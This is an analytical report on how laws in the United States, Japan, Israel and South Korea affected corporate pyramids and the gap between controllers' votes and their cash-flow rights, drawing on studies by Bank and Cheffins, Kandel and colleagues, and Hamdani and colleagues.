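Most companies kept their large stakes in other companies in the years just after 1935, which suggests that the tax did not break up the pyramids quickly. Bank and Cheffins used the reports that large shareholders had to file with the SEC to follow 424 corporate stakes of at least 10% from 1936 to 1938. Over the three years, the owners of only 40 stakes sold enough to stop reporting. About 80% of the stakes did not change in 1936, and 88% did not change in 1938. Owners increased 24 stakes and reduced 62 in 1936, and increased 18 and reduced 30 in 1938.

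Bank and Cheffins think the tax was too light. In 1937 it came to 0.57% of corporate net profits. A federal committee on economic concentration concluded in 1941 that its effect had been "rather negligible".

Morck's main evidence for a fast effect was a 1937 list by the Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, of 30 companies that had recently simplified their structures. Bank and Cheffins found that only seven of the 30 belonged to pyramids. Six of those were utilities, and the tax did not appear to have prompted any of the seven reorganisations. Kandel and his co-authors report that two of the 30 cited the tax, one in the Du Pont group and one in the Mellon group, so even this more favourable reading provides evidence about only two companies.

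So the tax did not dismantle the pyramids in the 1930s. But Bank and Cheffins's data end in 1938, so they cannot rule out a larger effect in the 1940s, when tax rates were higher. They thought the disruption of the war made a delayed reaction unlikely, but Kandel and his co-authors later found that most of the decline came after 1940. Kandel and his co-authors give three main arguments for the tax as a cause.

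Dividends between companies peaked in 1935 as a share of all dividends, then fell to very little during the 1940s. One would expect this if groups were avoiding the tax, but part of the pattern may come from changes in reporting, because the figures are from tax returns. When Congress ended most consolidated returns in 1934, companies had to start reporting dividends they had previously cancelled out within the group. When it allowed consolidated returns again in 1942, many of those dividends could disappear from the figures even if no group restructured.

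The average stake that groups held in the companies they controlled rose from 66% in 1940 to 75% in 1950. Groups may have bought more shares to qualify for the exemption, but the average would also have risen if they had sold their smallest stakes. Many of the stakes in 1950 were below 85%, well short of the 95% that Bank gives as the real threshold.

The number of levels in the surviving groups fell from an average of 2.8 in 1940 to 2.2 in 1950. (Kandel and his co-authors do not say clearly whether they count the top company, but some of their groups have too few levels for it to be included.) Fewer levels mean less tax, but the utility Act accounts for part of the fall. Two utility groups survived to 1950, and the average for such groups fell from four levels to two. If each lost two levels, that alone would lower the average across the 16 continuing groups by about 0.25, about two-fifths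 of the total fall.

Whatever the cause, these changes would have considerably narrowed the gap between the top company's votes and its share of the cash flow in the groups that survived. As a rough guide, a top company with 66% at each of 2.8 links has about 31% of the bottom company's cash flow, while one with 75% at each of 2.2 links has about 53%. The gap falls from 35 percentage points to 22.

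### The Investment Company Act of 1940

A fund that owns shares in many companies can also be the top of a pyramid. Sweden's Wallenberg family controls its group through such a fund. Roosevelt warned in 1938 that investment trusts were "second only to the holding company" as a way to centralise control over industry.

The Investment Company Act of 1940 covered listed companies whose assets were mainly shares in other companies. Kandel and his co-authors write that such a company had to disclose more and borrow less. It could not do business with the companies whose shares it held, and its executives and shareholders could not take part in managing them. A family that ran its group through such a company would have become a passive investor. Bank and Cheffins add that the Act barred an investment company from owning more than 5% of another, which stopped funds from forming pyramids of their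 own.

The Act exempted holding companies in utilities and railways. It also exempted those that owned more than 50% of their subsidiaries, which gave the rest a reason to hold majorities. If 20% is enough for control, a person with 20% at each link in a chain of three companies can control the bottom one with a right to only 0.8% of its cash flow. If the two lower holdings must exceed 50%, he needs just over 5%. That stake is still small because the Act set no minimum for his holding in the top company.

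Evidence that the Act changed much is weak. None of the groups appears on the SEC's 1949 list of companies facing action under it. Kandel and his co-authors point out that average stakes in all the surviving groups exceeded 50% by 1950, as one would expect if groups had sought the exemption. But in 1940 the average was already above 50% in every group except the Pennsylvania Railroad, and railways were exempt anyway. The Act may have led groups to raise or sell some individual minority stakes, which the averages would not show. Its larger effect may have been to close off an easy way to build new pyramids.

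### Why the causes are hard to separate

According to the published study, 13% of the companies that left groups between 1937 and 1950 were on the SEC's list of companies restructuring under the utility Act. The 2013 paper gives the share as one sixth. Both figures may understate the Act's role, because most of the departing companies were unlisted subsidiaries, many with few or no outside shareholders. Among the listed companies that left, where the gap between control and ownership mattered most, the share was 35%.

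The Act also affected many companies in groups that were not purely utilities. In 1932, 19 of the 35 listed companies in the Morgan group were utilities, as were 15 of the 22 in the Mellon group. Both groups had disappeared by 1950. The Act cannot fully explain this, since Mellon without its utilities would still have had seven listed companies, more than enough to count as a group.

Many railway groups disappeared in the 1930s, although the utility Act and the Investment Company Act did not apply to them and the dividend tax largely spared them until 1942. Kandel and his co-authors suggest that the Depression and competition from trucks were responsible. Similar pressures could have broken up some groups in other industries even without legislation.

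Families controlled about half of the groups before 1940 but only about a quarter of those left in 1950. The decline in their share fits almost every explanation, so it does little to show which laws mattered. Families who lived on dividends had more reason to object to the dividend tax than the managers of a widely held company did. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made it harder for controllers to take value from outside shareholders, which would also have made groups less attractive to families. Estate taxes were a concern only for families.

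Kandel and his co-authors find little sign that antitrust cases broke up the groups. The government brought 640 such cases in the 1940s, up from 66 in the 1930s, but only 15 involved group companies. Four of those companies were listed, and courts dismissed the cases against two of them.

The role of estate taxes is less clear. The top rate rose steeply in the 1930s, which could have forced heirs to sell. But in about half of the 20 family groups that Kandel and colleagues list, the controller outlived the group, and many families used trusts and foundations to reduce the tax. Kandel and colleagues leave the question open in the 2013 paper, and in the published version they say only that estate taxes and securities laws "may have also worked against" the groups. They conclude that no single reform broke up the groups at once, and that lasting public hostility to big business kept the groups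 under pressure.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the study does not show that the combination was necessary. It covered fewer than 30 groups and had no data for most of the 1940s, so it could not tell whether several laws each had a small effect or one law, together with the war and changing markets, had most of the effect. The evidence is strongest for the utility Act because the SEC named the companies the Act affected. It is plausible that the dividend tax contributed in the 1940s, but nobody has measured its effect.

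### The tax today

The tax on dividends between companies still exists. Under the rules that took effect in 2018, a company can deduct 50% of a dividend if it owns less than 20% of the payer, 65% if it owns from 20% up to 80%, and generally all of it if it owns 80% or more. At the 21% corporate tax rate, these deductions leave an effective tax on the dividend of 10.5%, 7.35% and zero, respectively.

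At a tax rate of 7.35%, a dividend that passes up through four companies loses 26% of its value, three times as much as in 1936. The tax may therefore do more to discourage new pyramids than it did to dismantle the old ones. Bank and Cheffins cite a study of 45 countries in which only three taxed such dividends. Britain has few pyramids without relying on such a tax. Kandel and his co-authors credit a 1968 takeover rule that requires anyone bidding for 30% of a company to bid for all of it.

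The American tax also applies only when a company pays a dividend. A controller who wants control more than income can avoid it by reinvesting profits within the lower companies, and still decide how those companies use the money.

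## What happened when Japan and Israel acted against pyramids across the economy?

Japan under American occupation and Israel from 2013 limited business groups in every industry. The American utility Act had covered only one industry, and the tax on dividends had made pyramids more expensive without banning them. In Japan, the occupation authorities took the controlling families' shares and sold them to others. Israel let controllers keep their wealth but gave them six years to cut their pyramids to two levels of public companies.

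### How the occupation dissolved Japan's family groups

Before the Second World War, families such as the Mitsui controlled large pyramids called *zaibatsu*. Hamdani and colleagues report that these groups held more than a quarter of Japan's capital assets, and a much larger share in heavy industry. The four leading groups had hundreds of companies, which traded with one another and shared staff.

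The Americans blamed the groups for weak competition and great inequality, and thought the groups had helped bring about the militarism of the 1930s. They cared much less about how outside shareholders were treated. Hamdani and his co-authors cite Franks, Mayer and Miyajima, who argue that small investors in Japan trusted the families to treat them fairly. Because the Americans wanted to end the families' power and redistribute their wealth, narrowing the gap between the families' votes and their ownership would not have been enough.

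A new body, the Holding Company Liquidation Commission, carried out the break-up. It took the shares that the holding companies and their main subsidiaries owned in other group companies, and family members' shares. The authorities dissolved the major holding companies and banned new ones. They made some of the remaining companies give up subsidiaries and others issue new shares, which diluted the old owners' stakes. They also removed the prewar managers and barred them from office.

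The historian Bisson estimated that the shares the Commission and a few other agencies took were worth over 40% of Japan's corporate assets. In Yafeh's sample of group companies, the Commission took 30% of a company's shares on average, which would often be enough to control a company with many small shareholders.

Japan's method was much harsher than the American one. When an American holding company distributed its utility shares, the controller received his portion. In Japan, the Commission took the shares and left the family with neither the votes nor the cash flow.

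The Commission sold more than half of the shares to employees and to people who lived near the factories, often at low fixed prices. It supervised these sales closely so that nobody could build up a new controlling stake. By 1949–50, individuals held about 70% of all shares, the highest level in Japan up to then.

The ban on holding companies lasted for fifty years, until 1997. By then the families had long since lost their groups.

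### Why dispersed ownership did not last

The occupation authorities left the groups' banks almost untouched. In 1948 they considered breaking up the largest ones, but by then they were more worried about communism than about concentrated industry. The Tokyo Stock Exchange reopened in 1949, and in the early 1950s banks and companies began to buy large numbers of shares. By the middle of the decade, individuals owned no larger a proportion of shares than before the war.

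The banks often lent to companies from their old group and bought shares in them. The law at first limited a bank to owning 10% of a company, and later 5%, but insurers and other financial firms connected with the bank could also buy shares. Companies bought shares in one another too. The resulting networks became known as *keiretsu*.

When companies own shares in one another, small stakes can add up to control. If ten companies each own 3% of each of the others, friendly companies hold 27% of the votes in every one. That is usually enough for control, and the managers who cast those votes need not own any shares. The families permanently lost their control in excess of ownership, but managers could now use votes that other people had paid for. This control was looser than a pyramid's because it depended on cooperation among the managers and no single person commanded the whole network.

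Hamdani and his co-authors discuss two common explanations for the cross-holdings. One is that the reform left managers accountable to nobody, and banks and companies with large stakes then held them to account. The other is that managers wanted friendly shareholders who would refuse to sell to a hostile bidder. They question the second explanation because it is unclear who the bidders would have been, or why American companies with many small shareholders did not protect themselves in the same way.

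An essay in ProMarket suggests that the surviving banks were part of the reason. This would help explain the difference from the United States, where the law kept banks from taking a large role in owning and managing other companies. The sales may also have contributed. The Commission could choose only the first buyers, and employees who had bought at low fixed prices could resell at a quick profit once the exchange reopened.

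### Israel's pyramids and the 1990 rule on unequal votes

Israel's large groups mostly developed in the 1990s, when the country was already wealthy. Kosenko (2007), in *Evolution of Business Groups in Israel*, studied 650 public companies from 1995 to 2006 and found that twenty groups controlled about 160 of them, with almost half of the stock market's value.

One possible cause of the spread of pyramids is a 1990 rule that stopped companies from listing with more than one class of voting shares. A founder who could no longer issue ten-vote shares needed a four-link pyramid to keep control with the same small share of equity. Pyramids spread after 1990, which is consistent with founders switching from one device to the other.

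But other changes in the 1990s could have had the same effect. The government sold many state-owned companies, and private groups took over the main labour federation's businesses. After a committee reported in 1995, banks had to sell their industrial companies too. These sales put large companies on the market just as a few buyers could borrow heavily. Kosenko's data start five years after the rule, so they cannot show whether it changed anything, and no study seems to have separated its effect from that of the sales. A good test would be whether founders who could no longer issue high-vote shares were more likely than others to list subsidiaries.

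By 2010, 24 groups controlled 136 of Israel's 596 public companies and about 68% of the market's value, according to a government committee. The largest pyramid had seven tiers, and the OECD reports that the committee found three or more tiers in 58% of the groups. In more than a third of the public companies with a controlling shareholder, that shareholder had put up less than half of the capital. Buyers paid about 27% extra for a controlling stake, more than double the world average, which suggests they expected considerable private benefits from control.

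### What the 2013 law required

The committee at first favoured stronger rights for outside shareholders, such as special majority votes. Its final report instead proposed a limit of two levels for new groups and three for existing ones. In December 2013 parliament passed a stricter measure, the Law for Promotion of Competition and Reduction of Concentration. It banned pyramids of four or more levels from December 2017 and pyramids of three or more from December 2019. The law gave existing groups time to adjust but no permanent exemption.

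In *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law*, a review for Israel's parliament, Botosh (2020) explains that the top company counts as a level. A level is essentially any company that has offered shares or bonds to the public, according to IFLR's *Developments in the Israeli corporate law*. A private company, such as a holding company, therefore counts if it has publicly traded bonds, but not otherwise. A company listed only abroad does not count.

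If half of the shares is enough for control at every link, a controller can run the bottom company of a seven-level pyramid with a claim to 0.8% of its cash flow. In a two-level pyramid, the controller needs 25%. This increase depends partly on the 1990 rule, because ten-vote shares at both levels would bring the minimum back down to 0.8%. Because private companies are exempt, a controller can also put a half-owned private company above two public levels, which lowers the minimum to 12.5%.

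Another part of the law separated finance from other business. Anyone who controlled a large non-financial company, or held 5% of one, could no longer control a large bank, insurer or investment manager. "Large" meant assets of over 40 billion shekels for a financial firm and, generally, annual sales or debts of over 6 billion for other companies. Eight groups controlled both kinds of company. Three sold their financial firms and three sold or reduced their other holdings. The Arison group gave up control of both. The Ofer group split in two, with Liora Ofer controlling the property business and Eyal Ofer the stake in a bank.

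The law also made officials consider a group's total power before giving it a licence for essential services. In 2017, a committee opposed a new electricity licence for the Idan Ofer group, which already held about 20 licences and similar rights in nine sectors and had a share in a television channel. Two years later, the committee agreed to further licences if the group sold its media holdings and stayed out of the Israeli media for 25 years. This condition dealt with Ofer's influence rather than the gap between his control and his ownership, so it would have made sense even if he had owned every share in his companies.

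### What happened to the groups

Hamdani and his co-authors counted 34 groups in 2008 and 13 in 2019, using the same threshold of three listed companies as the study of American groups. The number of listed companies in groups fell from 114 in 2012 to 72, and no pyramid with more than two levels remained. Hamdani and his co-authors say that wedges in the surviving groups shrank, but they do not give figures. The average controlling stake did not change, so the wedges must have shrunk mainly because chains became shorter. With a stake of 60% at each link, for example, going from four levels to two would reduce the wedge from 47 percentage points to 24.

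The groups' share of the market's value also fell sharply, but most of the fall came before the first deadline in 2017.

| Source of the count | 2010 | Middle of the decade | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdani and colleagues | Over 70% | – | About 30% (2019) |
| Kosenko, cited by Botosh | About 70% | 23% (2015) | 24% (2018) |
| Israel Securities Authority, cited by Botosh | 54% | 34% (2014) | 34% (2017) |

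The Securities Authority's figures for 2010 are lower partly because it counted only groups active in at least two fields. Its figures and Kosenko's both show no further decline after the middle of the decade.

The law may still have contributed to the early fall. Botosh notes that some companies started to reorganise soon after the committee published its first proposals in October 2011. But the two-level limit could directly explain only part of the change. According to the OECD, companies at the third level or below made up 14% of the market's value, while the groups' share fell by about 40 percentage points on Hamdani's count. Some of the rest came from falling share prices at groups with large debts, which reduced their share of the market even where the controller kept every company.

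### The same families in control

The two-level limit directly affected 28 listed companies, and the separation of finance from other business affected another nine. In 21 cases, the group complied by delisting the company or merging it with another company in the group. Both steps can remove a level, so the 21 were probably all among the first 28, which would be three-quarters of them.

Suppose a family owns half of public company A, which owns half of B, which owns half of C. The family controls half of C's votes but has only 12.5% of its cash flow, a wedge of 37.5 percentage points. B then buys out C's other shareholders and delists C, which brings the group within the two-level limit. C is now effectively a division of B, in which the family has half the votes and 25% of the cash flow, so the wedge falls to 25 points. B now bears all of C's losses, but the family still chooses the managers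 of all three businesses.

With only two listed companies left, the group would also drop out of Hamdani's count, as some American groups may have done, even though the family had given up nothing. The headline figures therefore overstate how much control the families lost.

A study by the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange examined 25 companies, worth 30.6 billion shekels, that controllers had delisted. Slightly more than half of that value stayed on the exchange as part of the companies' listed parents. The rest left the exchange when groups sold two companies to private buyers and took a third private. Hamdani and his co-authors compare the cost of buying out shareholders to a one-time tax on the controller's wealth. The buyouts improved controllers' incentives but did little to reduce their power.

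Some groups looked for cheaper ways to comply. In 2017, IDB Development, which had a four-level pyramid, announced that it would sell its shares in Discount Investments to a designated private company and lend that company the money to buy them. A Justice Ministry official told a parliamentary committee that the sale seemed to have no business purpose except to avoid the law.

Discount Investments also controlled a property company that in 2019 cut its stake in Gav-Yam to 34.9% and declared that it no longer controlled Gav-Yam. Two campaign groups objected that no other shareholder had a comparable stake and that Eduardo Elsztain, who controlled the Discount Investments group, still controlled Gav-Yam's board. If they were right, the sale widened the gap between Elsztain's control and his ownership, because he kept his power while his share of Gav-Yam's profits fell. The Justice Ministry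 was still reviewing the case in early 2020. The Discount Investments group was the only one whose compliance was in dispute.

### How much was due to debt?

Many Israeli controllers had borrowed to buy their companies, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 cut the value of those companies. The largest group, IDB, came close to failure in 2013 and passed to a new controlling shareholder. Hamdani and his co-authors find that groups that sold companies to outsiders after 2013 did so mostly because of financial distress. In several cases creditors took control.

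The Securities Authority examined what companies themselves reported. Between September 2010 and the end of 2018, 68 companies removed a level from their pyramids.

| Reason the company gave | Companies |
|---|---|
| Financial difficulties | 31 |
| Business strategy | 20 |
| The 2013 law | 11 |
| Stock exchange listing requirements | 4 |
| No information | 2 |

This probably understates the law's effect, because the period begins before anyone on the committee had proposed a limit, and a company that reorganised because it expected the law might have given business strategy as the reason. Of the 29 companies on a separate list that changed their structure after the law passed, 14 gave the law as a reason.

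Stricter lending rules from bank and insurance supervisors made it harder for groups to wait for better times. Hamdani and his co-authors attribute some of these rules to the 2013 law, but Botosh found that nobody had ever put the law's own credit provisions into effect. Until 2011, a bank could lend a single group of borrowers up to 30% of its capital. The bank supervisor cut this to 25%, and in 2015 began using a narrower measure of capital that was about 40% smaller. Together these changes roughly halved the limit. The 20 largest groups of borrowers received 54.6% of bank lending to businesses in 2008 and 30.4% in 2017.

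Debt therefore seems to explain more of the groups' decline than the law does. The best evidence that the law had an effect is that the pyramids did not return. Seven companies added a third level between 2010 and 2018, which shows that controllers still found tall pyramids attractive, but the law required the companies to remove it. Without the law, new owners could have borrowed again and rebuilt the chains once credit became easier after the financial crisis.

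### Who gained the influence?

The head of the Securities Authority, Shmuel Hauser, proposed a different test of success, which was how widely the public came to own shares, according to The Jerusalem Post's *SEC Chairman Anti concentration law should spread corporate ownership among public*. There was progress on that test. The proportion of public companies with no controlling shareholder rose from 11% in 2010 to 20% in 2018. In the 20 most valuable companies, the share of stock not held by insiders or large holders rose from 47.6% in 2010 to 73.5% in 2019, though more than half of that increase came before the law passed.

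The public owns much of this stock only through pension funds and insurers, which held 15.3% of listed shares in 2013 and 22.7% in 2019. Reichman University's *Background Material for the December 2022 Meeting* (2022) reports that eight of the 49 institutions managed more than 80% of the public's long-term savings at the end of 2021. An official team that reviewed the separation of finance from other business worried that a few managers could sway shareholder votes and the choice of directors. The Capital Market Authority, which supervises the institutions, disagreed, arguing that savers could move their money, that fees had fallen and that smaller managers were gaining ground.

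As in Japan, financial firms in Israel gained influence as families lost it. But Israel's institutions face limits on how much of a company they can own, and Hamdani and his co-authors found that they had not become dominant in the companies that left groups. Their managers still vote on shares that savers paid for, so breaking up a pyramid can leave someone else in charge of other people's votes, even if no single manager has a controlling stake.

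### Do structural bans work better than governance reforms?

Hamdani and his co-authors compare Japan and Israel with the United States, where pyramids also declined, and Korea, where the largest groups continued to grow. They conclude that governments should use several measures designed for business groups and keep them in place for many years. Regulators apply ordinary antitrust law to one industry at a time, so they miss a group with moderate power in many industries. Rules that protect outside shareholders do not reduce a controller's political influence. Hamdani and his co-authors also stress the need for lasting political support, and in their ProMarket essay they recommend some separation between groups and their financial firms.

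The paper calls these conclusions "tentative conjectures" because it covers only four countries, which were not chosen at random. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which difference between them mattered. Korea relied mainly on governance reforms after its 1997 crisis, but its policies also changed with each government, and the paper lists several structural limits that Korea adopted and later weakened. Korea's experience could show that governance reforms are ineffective, or only that inconsistent policies are.

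Japan does not fit the claim about persistence well. The paper's summary groups it with the United States as a country that applied its measures consistently, but the text says that Japan's government dropped the policy after the occupation ended in 1952. The families still did not return. Taking their shares may have made a long campaign unnecessary, although the ban on holding companies stayed in force and would have hindered anyone trying to rebuild a pyramid. Few governments could take shares this way, because the Americans had the powers of a military occupier.

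Korea's governance reforms were mainly meant to help outside shareholders, so the size of the business groups is a poor measure of whether the reforms worked. A group can grow because its products sell well, as Samsung's did, while its controller treats shareholders better than before.

Britain, which the comparison leaves out, would be evidence against its conclusion if the British takeover rule keeps pyramids rare there, as Kandel and his co-authors believe. A fair comparison would include more countries like Britain and any that banned pyramids but failed to get rid of them.

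Israel could provide better evidence, because the law forced changes at the third level of a pyramid and left companies at the second level alone. Researchers could compare second-level and third-level companies within the same group, which would remove much of the effect of the group's debts. Botosh mentioned in 2020 that economists at the Bank of Israel were preparing a large study of the law. Hamdani and colleagues published the final version of their comparison in November 2021, with data up to 2019, and no later study seems to have measured the law's effect on votes and cash-flow rights.

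The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the published one. A ban on extra levels can remove tall pyramids and keep them from returning, while better treatment of shareholders does not guarantee that result. Whether the ban also weakens the people at the top depends on whether they can afford to buy out the other shareholders.

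## Did Korea's limits on circular shareholding narrow the gap?

Most of South Korea's largest companies belong to family-run business groups called *chaebol*, and many families used to keep control of their groups through circular shareholdings. Since 2014, the law has stopped the biggest groups from forming new loops, and almost all of these groups have removed their old ones. But the families' position has hardly changed. They still directly own only about 3.5% of the shares in their groups' companies, while the companies own more than half.

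### What the law prohibits

Korea's rules are in the *Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act*, which the Korea Fair Trade Commission enforces. Hamdani and colleagues date the first limits on shareholdings between affiliates to 1986. Article 21 bans two affiliates in a large group from owning each other's shares. A group could avoid this ban by adding a third company to form a loop in which no two companies owned shares in each other.

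On the last day of 2013, parliament voted to close this gap, and the change took effect in July 2014. Under what is now Article 22, a company in a large group may not buy shares in a domestic affiliate if the purchase completes a loop of three or more stakes. A company already in a loop may not add to its stake, though it can buy its normal portion of a new share issue. If a merger creates a loop, the company has six months to undo it. It has three years if the loop came from a rescue that creditors approved.

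The Commission can fine an offender up to 20% of what the shares cost and order it to sell them. The offender also cannot vote those shares from the date of the order until it complies.

Loops that existed before July 2014 remained legal. A rewrite of the Act took effect on 30 December 2021, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*. Its Article 23 suspends a company's votes on loop shares that it already held when its group came under the limits. But the suspension applies only to groups that came under the limits after the rewrite took effect, so groups already under them, such as Hyundai Motor, kept both their loops and the votes.

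The Act requires groups with at least 5 trillion won of assets (about $3.5 billion) to disclose their shareholdings, but it bans mutual and circular shareholdings only in groups with assets of at least 0.5% of Korea's GDP. That threshold was 11.6 trillion won in 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea designates 92 conglomerates for disclosure requirements in 2025* (2025). In 2026, 102 groups had to disclose their shareholdings but only 47 faced the bans, so the other 55 could still legally form new loops.

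### Naming the controller

To apply these rules, the Commission has to decide which companies belong to a group and who controls it. The Act defines a business group as the companies under the de facto control of the "same person", which can be an individual or a company. Because the test is actual control, a person or company that owns very little can still count as the controller.

When the Commission names an individual rather than a company as a group's controller, the rules also cover his relatives, and he must disclose foreign affiliates in which he and his relatives own at least 20%. For years the Commission named the online retailer Coupang itself as the controller of the Coupang group, but in April 2026 it named the founder, Bom Kim. MLex's *South Korea raises number of large business groups, changes Coupang 'same person'* (2026) reports that Kim's brother had a senior role and influenced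 logistics and delivery policy, so the group no longer qualified for the exception that lets the Commission name a company. The Commission kept the company Dunamu, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, as the named controller of its group.

The Commission relies on groups to list their own companies. Submitting false data can bring up to two years in prison or a fine of 150 million won, about $100,000, according to a notice by the law firm Shin & Kim (2026) on revised guidelines for criminal referrals. That fine is trivial for a controller with trillions of won at stake. In August 2026 the Commission announced plans to impose separate financial penalties on controllers personally when their groups leave out affiliates, as Han (2026) reports in *Tougher Rules for Large Business Groups*.

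### Why the number of loops is misleading

The available counts show loops almost disappearing by 2020 and then returning in huge numbers.

| Date | Loops | Largest holder |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 462 (in ten groups) | Lotte, 417 |
| 2017 | 282 | – |
| 2020 | 16 | – |
| 2025 | 1,435 | Sajo, 1,426 |
| 2026 | 233 | Sajo, 220 |

The 2014 figure is the sum of the loops at the groups listed in Asia Economy's *Lotte, HD Hyundai, Hanjin, Hyosung... Seven of the Top 30 Groups*, including 14 at Samsung, eight at Hanjin and six at Hyundai Motor. The counts for 2017 and 2020 come from another Asia Economy report.

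The number of loops jumped in 2025 because the food group Sajo joined the disclosure list. The other four groups with loops had only nine between them: four at Hyundai Motor, two each at KG and Taekwang, and one at BS (Asia Economy, *13 Major Conglomerates, Including Hanwha and Eugene, Pledge 'Share-Based Compensation'*, 2025). Sajo's loops already existed, and its owners gained no new control when the Commission started counting them.

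The number of loops can be very large because every closed path counts separately. If company A owns shares in ten affiliates, which all own shares in the same ten other companies, and each of those owns a few shares in A, the group has 100 loops. Another layer of ten companies, linked in the same way, would make 1,000, even if the last layer held only 1% of A's votes in total. But a group with only one loop may depend on it for control.

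Sajo cut its circular shareholding loops from 1,426 to 220 in a year. It had only just reached the 5 trillion won threshold for disclosure, so it was too small for the ban to apply. Publicity and the prospect of stricter rules may have been enough to prompt the cut. KG and Taekwang removed their remaining loops over the same period (Seo, 2026, *Large Groups' Circular Shareholding Loops and Treasury Shares Decline*).

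### Families' stakes and their groups' stakes

The Commission also publishes two figures that come closer to measuring the gap between control and ownership. One is the family's direct stake, averaged over all the group's companies. The other is the internal stake, which adds to this the shares held by affiliates, executives and the group's foundations, and the shares that companies hold in themselves.

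| Groups covered | Year | Family's direct stake | Affiliates' stake | Total internal stake | Internal stake minus family stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a controlling person | 2024 | 3.5% | – | 61.1% | 57.6 points |
| All with a controlling person | 2025 | 3.7% | 55.9% | 62.4% | 58.7 points |
| All with a controlling person | 2026 | 3.5% | 55.5% | 61.4% | 57.9 points |
| The same 31 groups | 2015 | 11.4% | 49.4% | 64.3% | 52.9 points |
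| The same 31 groups | 2025 | 8.1% | 56.8% | 67.7% | 59.6 points |

Between 2021 and 2025, the family stake stayed between 3.5% and 3.7%, while the affiliates' stake rose from 51.7% to 55.9%. The difference fell slightly in 2026, but this may mean little because the number of groups rose from 81 to 89.

The comparison of 31 groups avoids this problem. It comes from the research firm Leaders Index, whose results Jeong (2026) reports in *Heads of Large Groups Gain Control Despite Smaller Personal Stakes*. The controllers' own average stake fell from 6.1% to 3.9% and their relatives' from 5.3% to 4.2%, while the affiliates' stake rose by more than the families' fell. So the difference widened by almost seven percentage points in the decade when most of the loops disappeared. (The family stakes are higher than in the Commission's figures, probably because of a different method of averaging.)

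Family ownership was also low before the ban. Endo's *Economic Democratisation and the Chaebol in Korea* reports that in 2013 the controllers of 43 groups personally owned an average of 2.09%.

These figures do not prove that the wedge widened, because they leave out what families own through other companies. Suppose a family owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a subsidiary with the same amount of share capital. The family's direct stake averages 25% across the two companies and the internal stake averages 50%, a difference of 25 points. If the holding company buys out the subsidiary's other shareholders, the internal stake rises to 75% and the difference doubles to 50 points. But the real wedge disappears, because the family then has half the votes and half the cash flow of both companies.

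A better test would trace each family's cash-flow rights through every company before and after 2014, but no published study seems to have done this. *A Heuristic Method for Resolving Circular Shareholdings of Korean Large Business Groups* (Park, 2013) notes that many earlier studies had examined whether loops harmed companies' value, but it is about choosing which stakes to sell. The available evidence therefore gives no sign that the gap narrowed overall, though it may have narrowed in some groups.

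### How Samsung removed its loops

In May 2015, Samsung announced that Cheil Industries, an affiliate in which the controlling Lee family had a large stake, would take over another affiliate, Samsung C&T, in exchange for shares. Investors saw the deal as a way to give the next generation of the family more control, according to GlobalCapital's *Chaebol under pressure*. The hedge fund Elliott, which owned about 7% of C&T, went to court to stop the merger, arguing that it was unfair to C&T's shareholders. Its challenge failed, and the merger went ahead.

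By November the Commission was investigating whether the merger had created a new loop, as MLex reported in *KFTC probing Samsung for alleged formation of new cross-shareholding structure* (2015). It decided that the merger had strengthened Samsung's existing loops, and that the battery maker Samsung SDI had to sell 5 million shares in the merged company, about 2.6% of the total. The family's heir, Lee Jae-yong, bought 1.3 million of them and a foundation he chaired bought 2 million, so about two-thirds of the shares went to Lee or the foundation.

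In 2018, group companies sold the other stakes that completed the loops, about 6% of C&T. Altogether they gave up almost 9% of C&T's votes, and Lee and the foundation acquired less than 2 percentage points of that. So the wedge at C&T narrowed by seven or eight percentage points.

But the family did not need those votes. It directly owned about 31% of C&T, which owned about 19% of Samsung Life, an insurer that owned about 8% of Samsung Electronics. Ending the loops did not change this chain, which entitled the family to about 0.5% of Samsung Electronics' profits (31% of 19% of 8%). The chain also let the family direct the insurer's votes in director elections, subject to a limit on the group's combined votes. The family held other shares in Samsung Life and Samsung Electronics, so its total stake was larger than 0.5%.

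The Act now makes moving shares to a foundation less useful. A group's foundation can vote its shares in a listed affiliate only on a few important matters, and only if the family and its associates, including the foundation, together have no more than 15% of the total votes. Since the Lees own much more than 15% of C&T, a foundation's shares would add nothing to their votes there.

### Why Hyundai Motor kept its loops

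Of the major groups that had loops in 2014, only Hyundai Motor still had any by the end of 2022. In its main loop, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis owns shares in Hyundai Motor, which owns shares in Kia, which owns about 17% of Mobis. Kia's stake in Mobis is more than twice as large as the controlling Chung family's. If Kia sold its stake to outsiders, the family would have a weaker hold on Mobis and, through Mobis, on the rest of the group. If the family bought the stake, it would have to pay about 1.7 trillion won for every 10 trillion won of Mobis's market value.

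In 2018 the group proposed to pay for this by merging part of Mobis into Hyundai Glovis, a logistics affiliate, and having the family sell Glovis shares and buy Mobis shares. Elliott and firms that advise shareholders on how to vote objected that the terms were bad for Mobis's shareholders, and the group withdrew the plan before the vote. Stronger outside shareholders had blocked a deal that might have hurt them, which also left the loop in place.

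Converting to a holding company would also have been difficult because a holding company that controls ordinary businesses may not own shares in domestic financial companies, and Hyundai Motor has large car-loan and credit-card businesses. The group can delay restructuring because the law does not require it to remove its old circular shareholdings.

### From loops to holding companies

Most groups that wanted a simpler structure chose a holding company. Korea banned holding companies in 1986 and allowed them again from February 1999, according to Endo's *Changes in Korea's Holding Company System*. Asia Economy's *Controlling Shareholders of Large Conglomerates Still Maintain Control Over Affiliates* (2025) reports that 45 of the 92 large groups had both a controlling shareholder and a holding company structure by September 2025, up from eight in 2016.

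This comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because shortly before the 2016 count the government raised the asset threshold for a large group to 10 trillion won, which temporarily removed many groups from the list. The number of holding companies within large groups rose more slowly, from 32 in 2013 to 41 in 2017 and 48 in 2021, according to Asia Economy's *Major Corporate Holding Companies Increase by 50% in 10 Years*.

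The Act prevents loops in such a structure by allowing shareholdings to run only downwards. The holding company may own subsidiaries, but no other domestic affiliates. The subsidiaries may own second-tier subsidiaries, which may generally own another domestic affiliate only if they own all of it. This leaves three tiers at which outside shareholders can invest: the holding company, its subsidiaries and the second-tier subsidiaries.

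At both lower links, the owner must hold at least 30% of a listed company or 50% of an unlisted one. The government raised these minimums from 20% and 40% in the 2020 rewrite, but existing holding companies could keep the lower stakes in subsidiaries they already had.

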